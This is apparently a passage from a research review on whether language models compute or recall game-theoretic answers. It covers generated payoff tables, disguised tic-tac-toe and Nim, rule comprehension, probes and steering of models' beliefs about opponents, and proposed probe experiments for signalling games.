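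Even an altered textbook game may already be in print. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoided this by filling payoff tables with random whole numbers from −9 to 9 and then rescaling them. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and whatever one wins the other loses. The model had to give the probability with which each player should choose each action.

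The researchers scored an answer by how much the two players together could gain by switching to their best replies. If A is the table of the row player's payoffs, and p and q are the two lists of probabilities, this is

E = maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ

E is zero only at an equilibrium. The team divided it by twice the range of the payoffs and counted an answer as a success if the result was below 0.10. They used the best of four answers for each game, so the success rates are higher than they would be for single answers.

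Most of the tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The next table gives its success rates on 50 games of each size, alongside those of two simple rules. One of these, the cautious rule, picks the single action whose worst outcome is least bad.

| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no examples | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% |
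| *All actions equally likely* | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| *Cautious rule* | 72% | 74% | 28% |

Nie and colleagues contrast these low scores with perfect accuracy on named games and conclude that the model recalls answers instead of computing them. But they don't tabulate the scores for named games, and the contrast may partly arise because the generated games are harder. The best-known named games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, often have an equilibrium in which each player takes a single action. The generated games can require players to randomise between actions, and the model had to write its answer in a fixed data format, with no working. The format alone can cause a model to fail. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a readable answer only 8% of the time, and Nie and colleagues don't treat its score as a measure of reasoning.

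The effect of the solved examples is harder to dismiss. After the model saw three solutions, its success rate on the smallest games fell from 34% to 10%, less than it would have scored by making every action equally likely. A model that knew roughly how to find an equilibrium should have improved, or at least done no worse. The drop is well outside the sampling error, which is at most about 7 points for each figure. The researchers suggest that the examples led the model to match templates. Comparing its wrong answers with the example solutions would show whether it was copying them.

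### What training on small games taught the model

The team then trained the model on fresh 2×2 and 3×3 games, so that no table appeared often enough for the model to memorise it. One method trained it on correct solutions, and the other gave it only a reward that increased as E decreased.

| Success rate after training | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On correct solutions, best of four answers | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
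| On correct solutions, first answer only | 100% | 84% | 33% | 12% |
| On the reward, best of four answers | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

The model had never trained on a 5×5 game, so its success there must come from an approximate method it learned, not from remembered answers. The reward-trained version was much less reliable, with success rates of 58%, 40% and 14% on 5×5 games in three separate training runs.

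Shuffling rows and columns or rescaling the payoffs changed the average score by less than 0.06. The paper presents this as evidence of a genuine algorithm. However, the margin for success is only 0.10, so a change of this size could still turn some correct answers into failures.

The model solved only 7% of games with 12 actions per player (12×12). Prompt length alone can't explain the failure, because the model still solved 83% of 3×3 games when the team added irrelevant text to make them as long as the 12×12 ones.

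In another control, the researchers enlarged the table by adding nine actions for each player that were never worth choosing, which left the equilibrium unchanged. The model trained on correct solutions succeeded in 95% of these games. When they put the same 3×3 block in the corner of an otherwise random 12×12 table, it succeeded in only 6%. They conclude that the model recognised which actions to ignore. That may be right, but a model that assigned all its probability to the first three actions would also do well in the first case and badly in the second, if the original block was in the corner both times. Shuffling the rows and columns of the padded tables would rule this out.

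### Generating signalling games

An experimenter could generate signalling games in the same way, but E would be a poor way to score them. Babbling is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, so a sender and receiver who ignored each other completely would get a perfect score. A better method is to generate the sender's payoffs together with the receiver's responses. Suppose the receiver takes action a after message m with probability r(a | m), and the sender earns u(s, a) when the state is s. The best message is then the one with the highest value of

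Σₐ r(a | m) u(s, a)

This usually gives one right answer, and training text is unlikely to contain that answer for those particular numbers. But as with the stated receiver in the coin game, the model doesn't have to work out what the receiver believes. It could also solve a generated game with a remembered method, such as this formula.

Nie and colleagues also prove that if no entry in the payoff table changes by more than δ, the E of a fixed answer changes by at most 2δ. The equilibrium may still jump to completely different probabilities, so after a small change a recited answer may be wrong but have an E near zero. Alterations should be large enough to give the old answer a high E, as the incentive flip in the coin game does.

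### Tic-tac-toe as a game about 15

Generated games avoid familiar answers, while disguised games keep them and test whether a model still plays well without recognising them. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* tests nine models on tic-tac-toe and several disguises of it. One disguise is the number game mentioned earlier, in which two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9 and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins.

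Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 sum to 15, and a tic-tac-toe board has eight winning lines. The following grid, called a magic square, matches each line with one of the sets.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Claiming 5 is the same as taking the centre, which is on four lines. The even numbers correspond to the corners, which are on three lines each, and the other odd numbers correspond to the edges, which are on two. Any winning or blocking move in one game therefore has a counterpart in the other.

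The game had three other disguises. The mildest kept the board but removed the game's name and replaced X and O with B and W. Another added 5 to every number, so players claimed numbers from 6 to 14 and needed a sum of 30. The last was a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps, in which each player claimed jump lengths from 1 to 9.

Each model played 100 games of every version against a perfect opponent. The researchers measured how often it chose a move that perfect play allows, leaving out positions in which every move was equally good. They also searched summaries of the model's reasoning for the name tic-tac-toe, to check whether it recognised the game without asking it directly. The next table shows the results for the ordinary game and the two hardest disguises.

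| Model | Good moves, ordinary game | Good moves, sum to 30 | Named the game | Good moves, river story | Named the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88% | 79% | 42% | 84% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96% | 99% | 26% | 70% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 78% | 54% | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 97% | 58% | 95% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% | 41% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 95% | 99% | 63% | 72% | 44% |
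| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 99.5% | 44% | 99% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% | 98% |
| GLM-5.2 | 96% | 94% | 28% | 96% | 76% |

The milder disguises, removing the name and changing the markers, moved each model's rate by less than 3 points. When the goal was to pick numbers that add up to 15, no model did worse than in the ordinary game and most did slightly better, perhaps because the magic square is a famous puzzle or because the models handle sums more reliably than positions on a board.

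Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite provides the best evidence here against pure recall. With sums to 30, it named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its traces, yet 99% of its moves were good. Even if all its mistakes came in the traces that didn't name the game, it would have made only about one mistake per hundred moves in those traces.

A model may also recognise a game without mentioning it. GPT-5.4 named tic-tac-toe in 49% of its traces when shown an ordinary board with the letters B and W, and GPT-5 mini did so in 36%. For these models, not naming the game is very weak evidence of not recognising it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in more than 99% of traces on that board and in 92% when it had to make 15, so its not naming the game on the harder version is stronger evidence. It may still have subtracted 5 from each number and rebuilt the magic square without thinking of tic-tac-toe.

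More reasoning also helped, which would be odd if the models were looking up stored moves. On the ordinary game, GPT-5 nano chose good moves 73% of the time at low reasoning effort and 88% at high effort, where its answers were about seven times longer. GPT-5 mini improved from 76% to 92%.

GPT-OSS 120B drew 80 of its 100 ordinary games against the perfect opponent but only 68 against a weaker one, because more games ended in unusable or illegal answers (23 instead of 8). It lost fewer games to the weaker opponent (9 instead of 12). The paper suggests that the weaker opponent's mistakes led to unusual positions that were rarer in training data, which would fit recall. The unfamiliar positions may have disrupted the model's answers, without making it lose more often.

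### Nim, where the method itself is famous

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from one pile. In the version the researchers used, whoever removes the last stone loses. To win, a player writes each pile as a sum of different powers of two and moves so that every power appears an even number of times across the remaining piles. This method does not apply near the end, when no pile has more than one stone.

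The starting piles were 1, 3, 5 and 7. Since 3 is 2 + 1, 5 is 4 + 1 and 7 is 4 + 2 + 1, there are four 1s, two 2s and two 4s. Every count is even, so the second player can force a win.

One disguise turned the piles into dimmable light bulbs, another reversed the game so that players added stones up to fixed targets, and a third told a story about four characters escaping across a grid. Most models still played almost perfectly. Scores dropped most in the reversed version, where GPT-OSS 120B fell from 98% to 92% good moves and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 100% to 95%. In that version, GPT-5.4 named Nim in only 76% of traces and GLM-5.2 in only 71%, but both made almost no mistakes.

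Nim is weaker evidence about recall than tic-tac-toe because one short rule covers every set of piles. A model that recognises the game can apply that rule to any of them, much as a model that knows the Crawford–Sobel formula can apply it to any bias. Disguising the game doesn't solve this problem, but changing the rules would. For instance, if players could remove at most two stones per turn, the first player could force a win from the same piles by taking one stone from the pile of five, but a model that relied on the ordinary rule would treat the starting position as lost.

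### Following rules whose words mean nothing

A model may also fail at a disguised game because it misunderstands the new rules. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested whether models understood rules, separately from strategy. They used 35 games written in a formal logical language, in which a rule might state that a square becomes empty when a piece leaves it. The models had to list the legal moves or work out the state of the game after one or more moves, and a simulator provided the correct answers.

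The experimenters ran every task with the original rule words and with three kinds of replacement: numbered placeholders such as "term1", unrelated dictionary words such as "chair", and random strings of letters and digits. The replacements left the logic unchanged. If a model moved a rook correctly only because it remembered chess, replacing the word "rook" would remove that help.

Even with the original words, some models made many mistakes. After a single move, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the new position perfectly in 96% of cases, GPT-OSS 120B in 81% and Llama 3.3 70B in only 31%. Llama's answers were usually mostly right, but one wrong fact made the whole answer count as wrong. If a model gets the position wrong, its next move may be poor for reasons unrelated to memory or strategy.

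This kind of test would be a useful first step with a disguised signalling game. Before asking Ines which wood to name in the owl story, an experimenter could ask who gains a point if the owl is in the south wood and Omar searches the north one. A model that can't answer hasn't understood the payoffs, so its message is little evidence of how it reasons about Omar.

### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to disagree. Qwen3.5-9B supposedly plays named games perfectly but failed on generated payoff tables, while disguises barely affected most of the models that played tic-tac-toe. Part of the difference is due to the models, since Qwen3.5-9B is small and the tic-tac-toe study included much stronger ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

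The models also differed in how much they could reason before answering. Those playing tic-tac-toe used high reasoning effort where the developer offered that setting, and often wrote thousands of tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) before a move. Qwen3.5-9B had to answer with only probabilities. Georgousis and colleagues report a limit of 50 output tokens, which would have left hardly any room for step-by-step reasoning if it applied throughout.

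Effort doesn't guarantee good play. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten of their Connect Four games against a search program of moderate strength, after about ten moves on average. They knew the rules well enough to beat a random player every time, but neither familiarity with this famous game nor their ability to look ahead was enough to beat the program.

Signalling games differ from tic-tac-toe and Nim most importantly in what the players know. In tic-tac-toe and Nim, both players see everything, so a model can find a good move by assuming the strongest possible reply, whatever the opponent believes. In a signalling game, the sender's best message depends on what the particular receiver knows and suspects. A sender who assumed the strongest possible receiver would never try to mislead anyone, because that receiver would see through every attempt. The tic-tac-toe results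 show that many models can work from unfamiliar rules, but not that they can predict how a receiver will respond.

### Separating recall from reading difficulty

A disguise can lower a score by hiding a familiar game or by making the task harder to read. The river story shows how easily these two effects could be confused. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in 26% of traces for the version with sums to 30 and in 19% for the river version, but its rate of good moves fell from 99% to 70%. The small difference in recognition can hardly explain that fall.

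The model wrote about 2,200 tokens per move in the ordinary game, 5,800 with sums to 30 and 8,800 in the story, which suggests that the story demanded more work. Nearly all the models wrote more as the tic-tac-toe disguises became harder, including those that still played perfectly. They may have been translating the rules into a familiar form or working through the consequences of each move in an awkward notation.

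Matching prompt length, as in the padded 3×3 games, is a sensible but insufficient control. A player can easily skip irrelevant text but has to understand every sentence of a story that contains the rules.

A better control would apply the same disguise to a game that the model can't remember. Suppose the owl story lowers a model's score on the textbook coin game from 95% to 75%. The experimenter could then generate a game of the same size with unfamiliar payoffs and present it both plainly and as an owl story. If the score on that game falls from 85% to 70%, reading difficulty probably accounts for about 15 of the 20 points lost on the coin game, and recall for at most about 5. If the score on the generated game doesn't fall, the 20-point drop on the coin game would be good evidence that the model had relied on recognising it. The model needs similar scores on the plain versions of the two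 games, because a score that is already low can't fall much further.

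## What models infer about the other player, and whether they use it

A sender who chooses the right message may have predicted the receiver's response or followed a rule that ignores the receiver. Researchers often can't tell which from behaviour alone, so some have looked inside models for a representation of the other player. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three open-weight models whose internal activity anyone can record.

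### Reading a belief from internal activity

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity from those numbers. The team ran thousands of games in which they knew the hidden quantity, recorded the numbers just before the model answered, and fitted a weighted sum:

f(h) = Wh + b

Here h is the recorded list, and W and b are weights and constants that the probe learns. The language model doesn't change. The team then tested the probe on new games. They call its output the model's *internal belief* and compare it with the *stated belief*, the model's answer to a direct question.

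| Game | Evidence in the prompt | Hidden quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated two-by-two games | Payoffs and earlier moves | How often the opponent plays A, or which of two types he is |
| Three-player poker with 20 cards | The bets and the model's own card | An opponent's card |
| The Chameleon | One-word clues from four players | The secret word, or which player doesn't know it |

In some two-by-two games without any earlier moves, the team also probed for the equilibrium.

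The Chameleon, a party game, is the closest of these to a signalling game. Three players know the secret word and one, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a clue and then votes on who the chameleon is. An obvious clue gives the word away, while a vague one makes the speaker look like the chameleon, so a clue affects the game only through what listeners infer from it. The probes measure what a listener has inferred, but they don't test whether a speaker anticipates those inferences.

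### Internal and stated beliefs

Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones for four of the five main quantities: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium, the poker card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word. For that, the team measured how closely the model's internal activity resembled each candidate word, because it couldn't use an ordinary probe. This cruder method may explain the result.

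The comparison favours the probe, which in the repeated games learned from about 2,600 examples labelled with the right answers. It could therefore correct any regular error, such as a tendency to overestimate how often the opponent plays A, while the stated beliefs got no such correction. Part of the gap may come from this training rather than from knowledge the model fails to express. The models also had to answer without reasoning in writing first. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason first, stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every case.

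Accuracy fell as the inference needed more steps. When the prompt said how often each of two types plays A, the larger models' internal beliefs identified the type more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When each type had different strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the models had to derive the strategies from payoff tables, accuracy for some was close to that of guessing.

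The models also had trouble revising their beliefs. Suppose one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63 ÷ 0.28, or 2.25. The models' internal beliefs followed such updates fairly well at first, but by round 10 the correlation with the correct updates had fallen below half its initial value, and the updates were too small. A receiver who hears several messages from the same adviser also has to make this kind of Bayesian update.

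Llama 3.1 70B may show the same weakness in poker. Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* compared 1,084 of the model's stated beliefs with two calculations, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The beliefs were closer to the cards-only calculation, as if the model had learned little from the betting, but the difference was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1.

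### From belief to action

If the opponent plays A with probability p, the model should also play A when

p[u(A, A) − u(B, A)] + (1 − p)[u(A, B) − u(B, B)] > 0

where u(A, B) is the model's payoff when it plays A and the opponent plays B. The team calculated what each model would have earned by applying this rule to the probe's estimate of p. In about 95% of games, it would have earned more than the model's own choice probabilities did.

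That percentage may overstate how badly the models played. A model that gives the better action 97% probability still earns slightly less than one that always chooses it. Unless the count excludes tiny gains, it mostly shows how often the probe's estimate points to the better action. The size of the gain is a better measure of how badly the model played.

In addition, about half of these games can't show whether a model uses its belief about the opponent. The payoffs were random, so the two differences in square brackets have the same sign about half the time, and one action is then better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so a model that plays A has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent.

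The team used *steering* to test whether the information the probe reads affects the model's choices. As the model chose, they added a scaled copy of the probe's weights to its internal activity, which pushes the probe's reading towards a particular belief, such as that the opponent holds a high card. They then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it makes when that belief is true. This happened in about 70% of trials in the repeated games, compared with 50% by chance, but only about half the time for gpt-oss in poker.

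Perhaps the models hold accurate beliefs and largely ignore them, or perhaps the pattern from which a linear probe reads a belief isn't the one the model uses. Sobotka and colleagues accept the second possibility but still call the result a *belief–action gap*, because they define an internal belief as whatever a linear probe can read, and the choice didn't reflect the accurate information available. The distinction matters for a sender, because a model that ignores its prediction of the receiver isn't reasoning about the receiver, while one that acts on a different and less accurate prediction is doing so badly.

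Stated beliefs have the same ambiguity. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters on five games, including Liar's Dice. They asked each model for an action and then, in a separate call, for a belief about the opponent's hidden state. The models put 39% to 53% of their probability on a best response to their stated belief, compared with 36% to 38% for random choice. Where a model's actions varied with the state of the game, the margin over chance was 19 percentage points for Qwen, 17 for Mistral and −4 for OLMo. The researchers point out that a model may have ignored its stated belief or acted on an unstated one.

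*STOCKTAKE* (2026) explains that when researchers compare an agent with a player who knows the hidden facts, the agent's shortfall combines the effects of what it didn't know and what it knew but failed to use. The calculation from the probe's estimate largely avoids this problem because it starts from information in the model's own activity.

### Writing the belief into the prompt

The team also wrote the probe's estimate into the prompt, so that the models could read a description of their opponent before choosing. This changed their choices a great deal but didn't consistently raise their payoffs, so difficulty in retrieving the belief can't be the whole problem. The models also have to combine the belief with the payoffs, and they couldn't do this in writing because they were told to reply with a single line.

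An older paper, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), found a similar failure without using a probe. Gemma2 27B had to choose between options with uncertain rewards. It worked out the right quantities in 89% of its written explanations, but didn't reliably choose the best action according to those quantities.

Newer models do better in simple games. If GPT-5.4 mini, answering without extended reasoning, had always chosen the best response to its own stated belief, its payoff would have risen in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

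### Swapping A and B

The first version of the paper reported that models favoured the first action on the list. When the best response was A, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best response was B, the probability was much lower and more variable, even if the model's internal belief clearly favoured B. The team then listed B before A. The extra probability stayed with A, so the revised paper describes a preference for the letter rather than the first position.

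Sobotka and colleagues made several other changes of this kind, but mostly checked only their effect on beliefs.

| Change | Accuracy of beliefs | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Actions listed as B and A | Nearly the same | Still biased towards A |
| Actions called Z and Y | Nearly the same | No check for letter bias |
| Poker cards called A to T instead of 1 to 20, with larger bets | Nearly the same | No check |
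| Two-by-two game told as a story about rival firms | No consistent fall, but smaller models were much worse at inferring the opponent's strategy | No check |

Writing the belief into the prompt reduced the bias, whichever order the letters were in. GPT-5.4 mini favoured B, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, showed little bias.

These checks suggest that the labels interfere with how models act on their beliefs more than with the beliefs themselves. The models stated their beliefs about the opponent's strategy by writing a probability next to each action's letter, and the accuracy of those answers hardly changed with the labels. The problem therefore isn't that these models can't handle unfamiliar letters.

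However, only the first row of the table compares beliefs and choices under the same change. Similar accuracy under two sets of labels also doesn't prove that a model represents the opponent the same way under both, because probes trained separately on each set may learn different patterns. Researchers could check this by training a probe on games labelled A and B and applying it unchanged to games labelled Z and Y.

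The letter bias may not even show that the model neglects its belief. Suppose a model weighs the payoffs correctly but has an extra preference for the letter A:

log [P(A) ÷ P(B)] = kΔ + c

Here Δ is how much more A earns than B given the model's belief, k is the model's sensitivity to payoffs, and c is its preference for the letter A. If k is 1 and c is 2, the model chooses A 95% of the time when A earns one point more, but chooses B only 27% of the time when B earns one point more. Such a model uses its belief in every choice but often appears to ignore it. If this account is right, mistakes should be common when the two payoffs are close and rare when they are far apart.

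Other studies have also found that labels affect choices. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) searched 325 combinations of labels for ones that would make a model initially choose a given action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. *SILICA* found large order effects, so a preference for certain letters can't explain every case.

One precaution is to vary the labels. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports drawing one of six letter pairs, such as J and F, for each trial and shuffling the order of the options in every round. This stops a favourite letter from raising the average rate of cooperation, but a model can still base individual choices on the letter. A model that chose only by letter would seem to cooperate about half the time, and a reader might mistake this for indecision about the game.

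### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe may detect something that only correlates with the belief. To check, the team trained a second linear classifier directly on the payoffs and earlier moves, without the language model. This classifier estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. That isn't surprising, because the strategy is close to a count of how often the opponent has played A, and a probe could compute that count from the model's record of individual moves.

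The evidence is better for the opponent's type and the equilibrium. The probe predicted both well, while the second classifier did no better than chance. Neither the type nor the equilibrium is a weighted sum of the information in the prompt, so the language model must have done some of the computation. It may have computed only intermediate quantities, which the probe then combined. Even if the model represented the type, that doesn't show that it used the representation to make its choice.

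Inside Llama, the opponent's type becomes much easier to read around layer 30, and the model's upcoming action becomes easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. This order is consistent with the model using the type to choose its action, but it would also appear if the model computed the type and then chose without it.

Good play doesn't prove that a model has inferred the opponent's type either. When the models had to infer the type from payoff tables, it was hardest to identify, yet Llama chose a best response 94% of the time. The team suggests that Llama may have responded directly to the earlier moves. A simpler explanation is that both replies may have been equally good. Each type in this condition follows the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and against an opponent who randomises in equilibrium, both replies earn the same on average. In the paper's example, the first type plays A about half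 the time, and either reply earns about 6.4 points on average. Unless the scoring breaks such ties, any choice counts as a best response.

### When models reason in writing

Models that write out their reasoning seem to connect belief and action more closely. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against simple programs. The study cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence to measure its belief about which opponent it faced and its intended action. Against a program that always cooperated, the model's belief settled at a median of 40% of the way through the reasoning, and its choice at 98%. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in intended action better than changes in intended action predicted later changes in belief.

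The model sometimes failed to identify its opponent, or identified it correctly and then changed its mind. In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat that ended with a wrong identification, the model had made the right one earlier in the round. A wrong identification did no harm when the best action was the same anyway. Against a program that chose at random, the model identified the opponent only 26% of the time but still gave the best action, defecting, an average probability of 87%.

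This is evidence of a sequence that looks like reasoning, but not that the model derived each step. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and all these opponents are textbook material, and the multiple-choice question about the opponent listed the possible answers. Tit-for-tat is easier to recognise in a list than to work out unaided.

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025, *LLMs as Strategic Agents*) tried to rule out memory with an unnamed game in which each player had six actions. They told models how many steps ahead the opponent reasoned and asked for the best response. Most models succeeded at fairly deep levels, and the reasoning models tested, now a generation or more old, did better than the others. So capable models can act on a belief about the opponent once they have one. But the prompt for the unnamed game told them to work through each step of the recursion, so success there shows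 that they can follow a known procedure with unfamiliar payoffs. It doesn't show whether they would start it unprompted.

### Probing a sender

No experiment here probes what a sender expects a receiver to do with a message, but the coin game could be used to do so. The probe would try to read the sender's estimate of q, the chance that the receiver believes her. Flipping the incentives alone would be a poor test, because if both players know about the flip, her interest and his likely response change together. A probe that seemed to detect her expectation that he won't believe her might only be detecting that their interests conflict.

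The experimenter can separate these by varying what the receiver thinks the sender wants. The next table assumes that the receiver believes a sender whose interests he thinks match his own, and does the opposite of what any other sender says.

| Sender's real interest | What the receiver thinks it is | Expected response | Best message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | Believes | Truth |
| Opposed | Aligned | Believes | Lie |
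| Aligned | Opposed | Inverts | Lie |
| Opposed | Opposed | Inverts | Truth |

The output of a probe for the expected response should vary with the second column and not with the first. The experimenter could train the probe on games that state how often the receiver has believed past messages, such as three in ten or nine in ten, with aligned and opposed senders equally common at every rate. The experimenter would then apply it to the four cases in the table, where the prompt contains no record and the model has to infer the response from what the receiver thinks. Only the sender's real interest differs between the first two rows, so if the probe's output changes between them, it is probably detecting the conflict of interest.

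The comprehension questions in the Crawford–Sobel benchmark covered only what each player wants. Researchers could also ask the sender directly how the receiver will respond, then compare this stated belief with the internal one.

Steering would then test whether the sender uses her expectation. Steering her from expecting to be believed towards expecting to be disbelieved should make an opposed sender switch from lying to telling the truth, and an aligned sender switch from telling the truth to lying. If steering only made the model more honest, both senders would move towards the truth. If the receiver has already guessed, as in Taylor and Bergen's turn-order test, neither sender should change her message.

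If steering has no effect, the experimenter can write the receiver's expected response into the prompt. If the model playing the sender then chooses the right message in all four cases, it can use a prediction about the receiver when it has one. The fault then lies either in forming that prediction or in connecting it to the choice of message. If the model keeps lying because interests conflict, even after reading that this receiver does the opposite of what he hears, it is following a rule about its own incentive.
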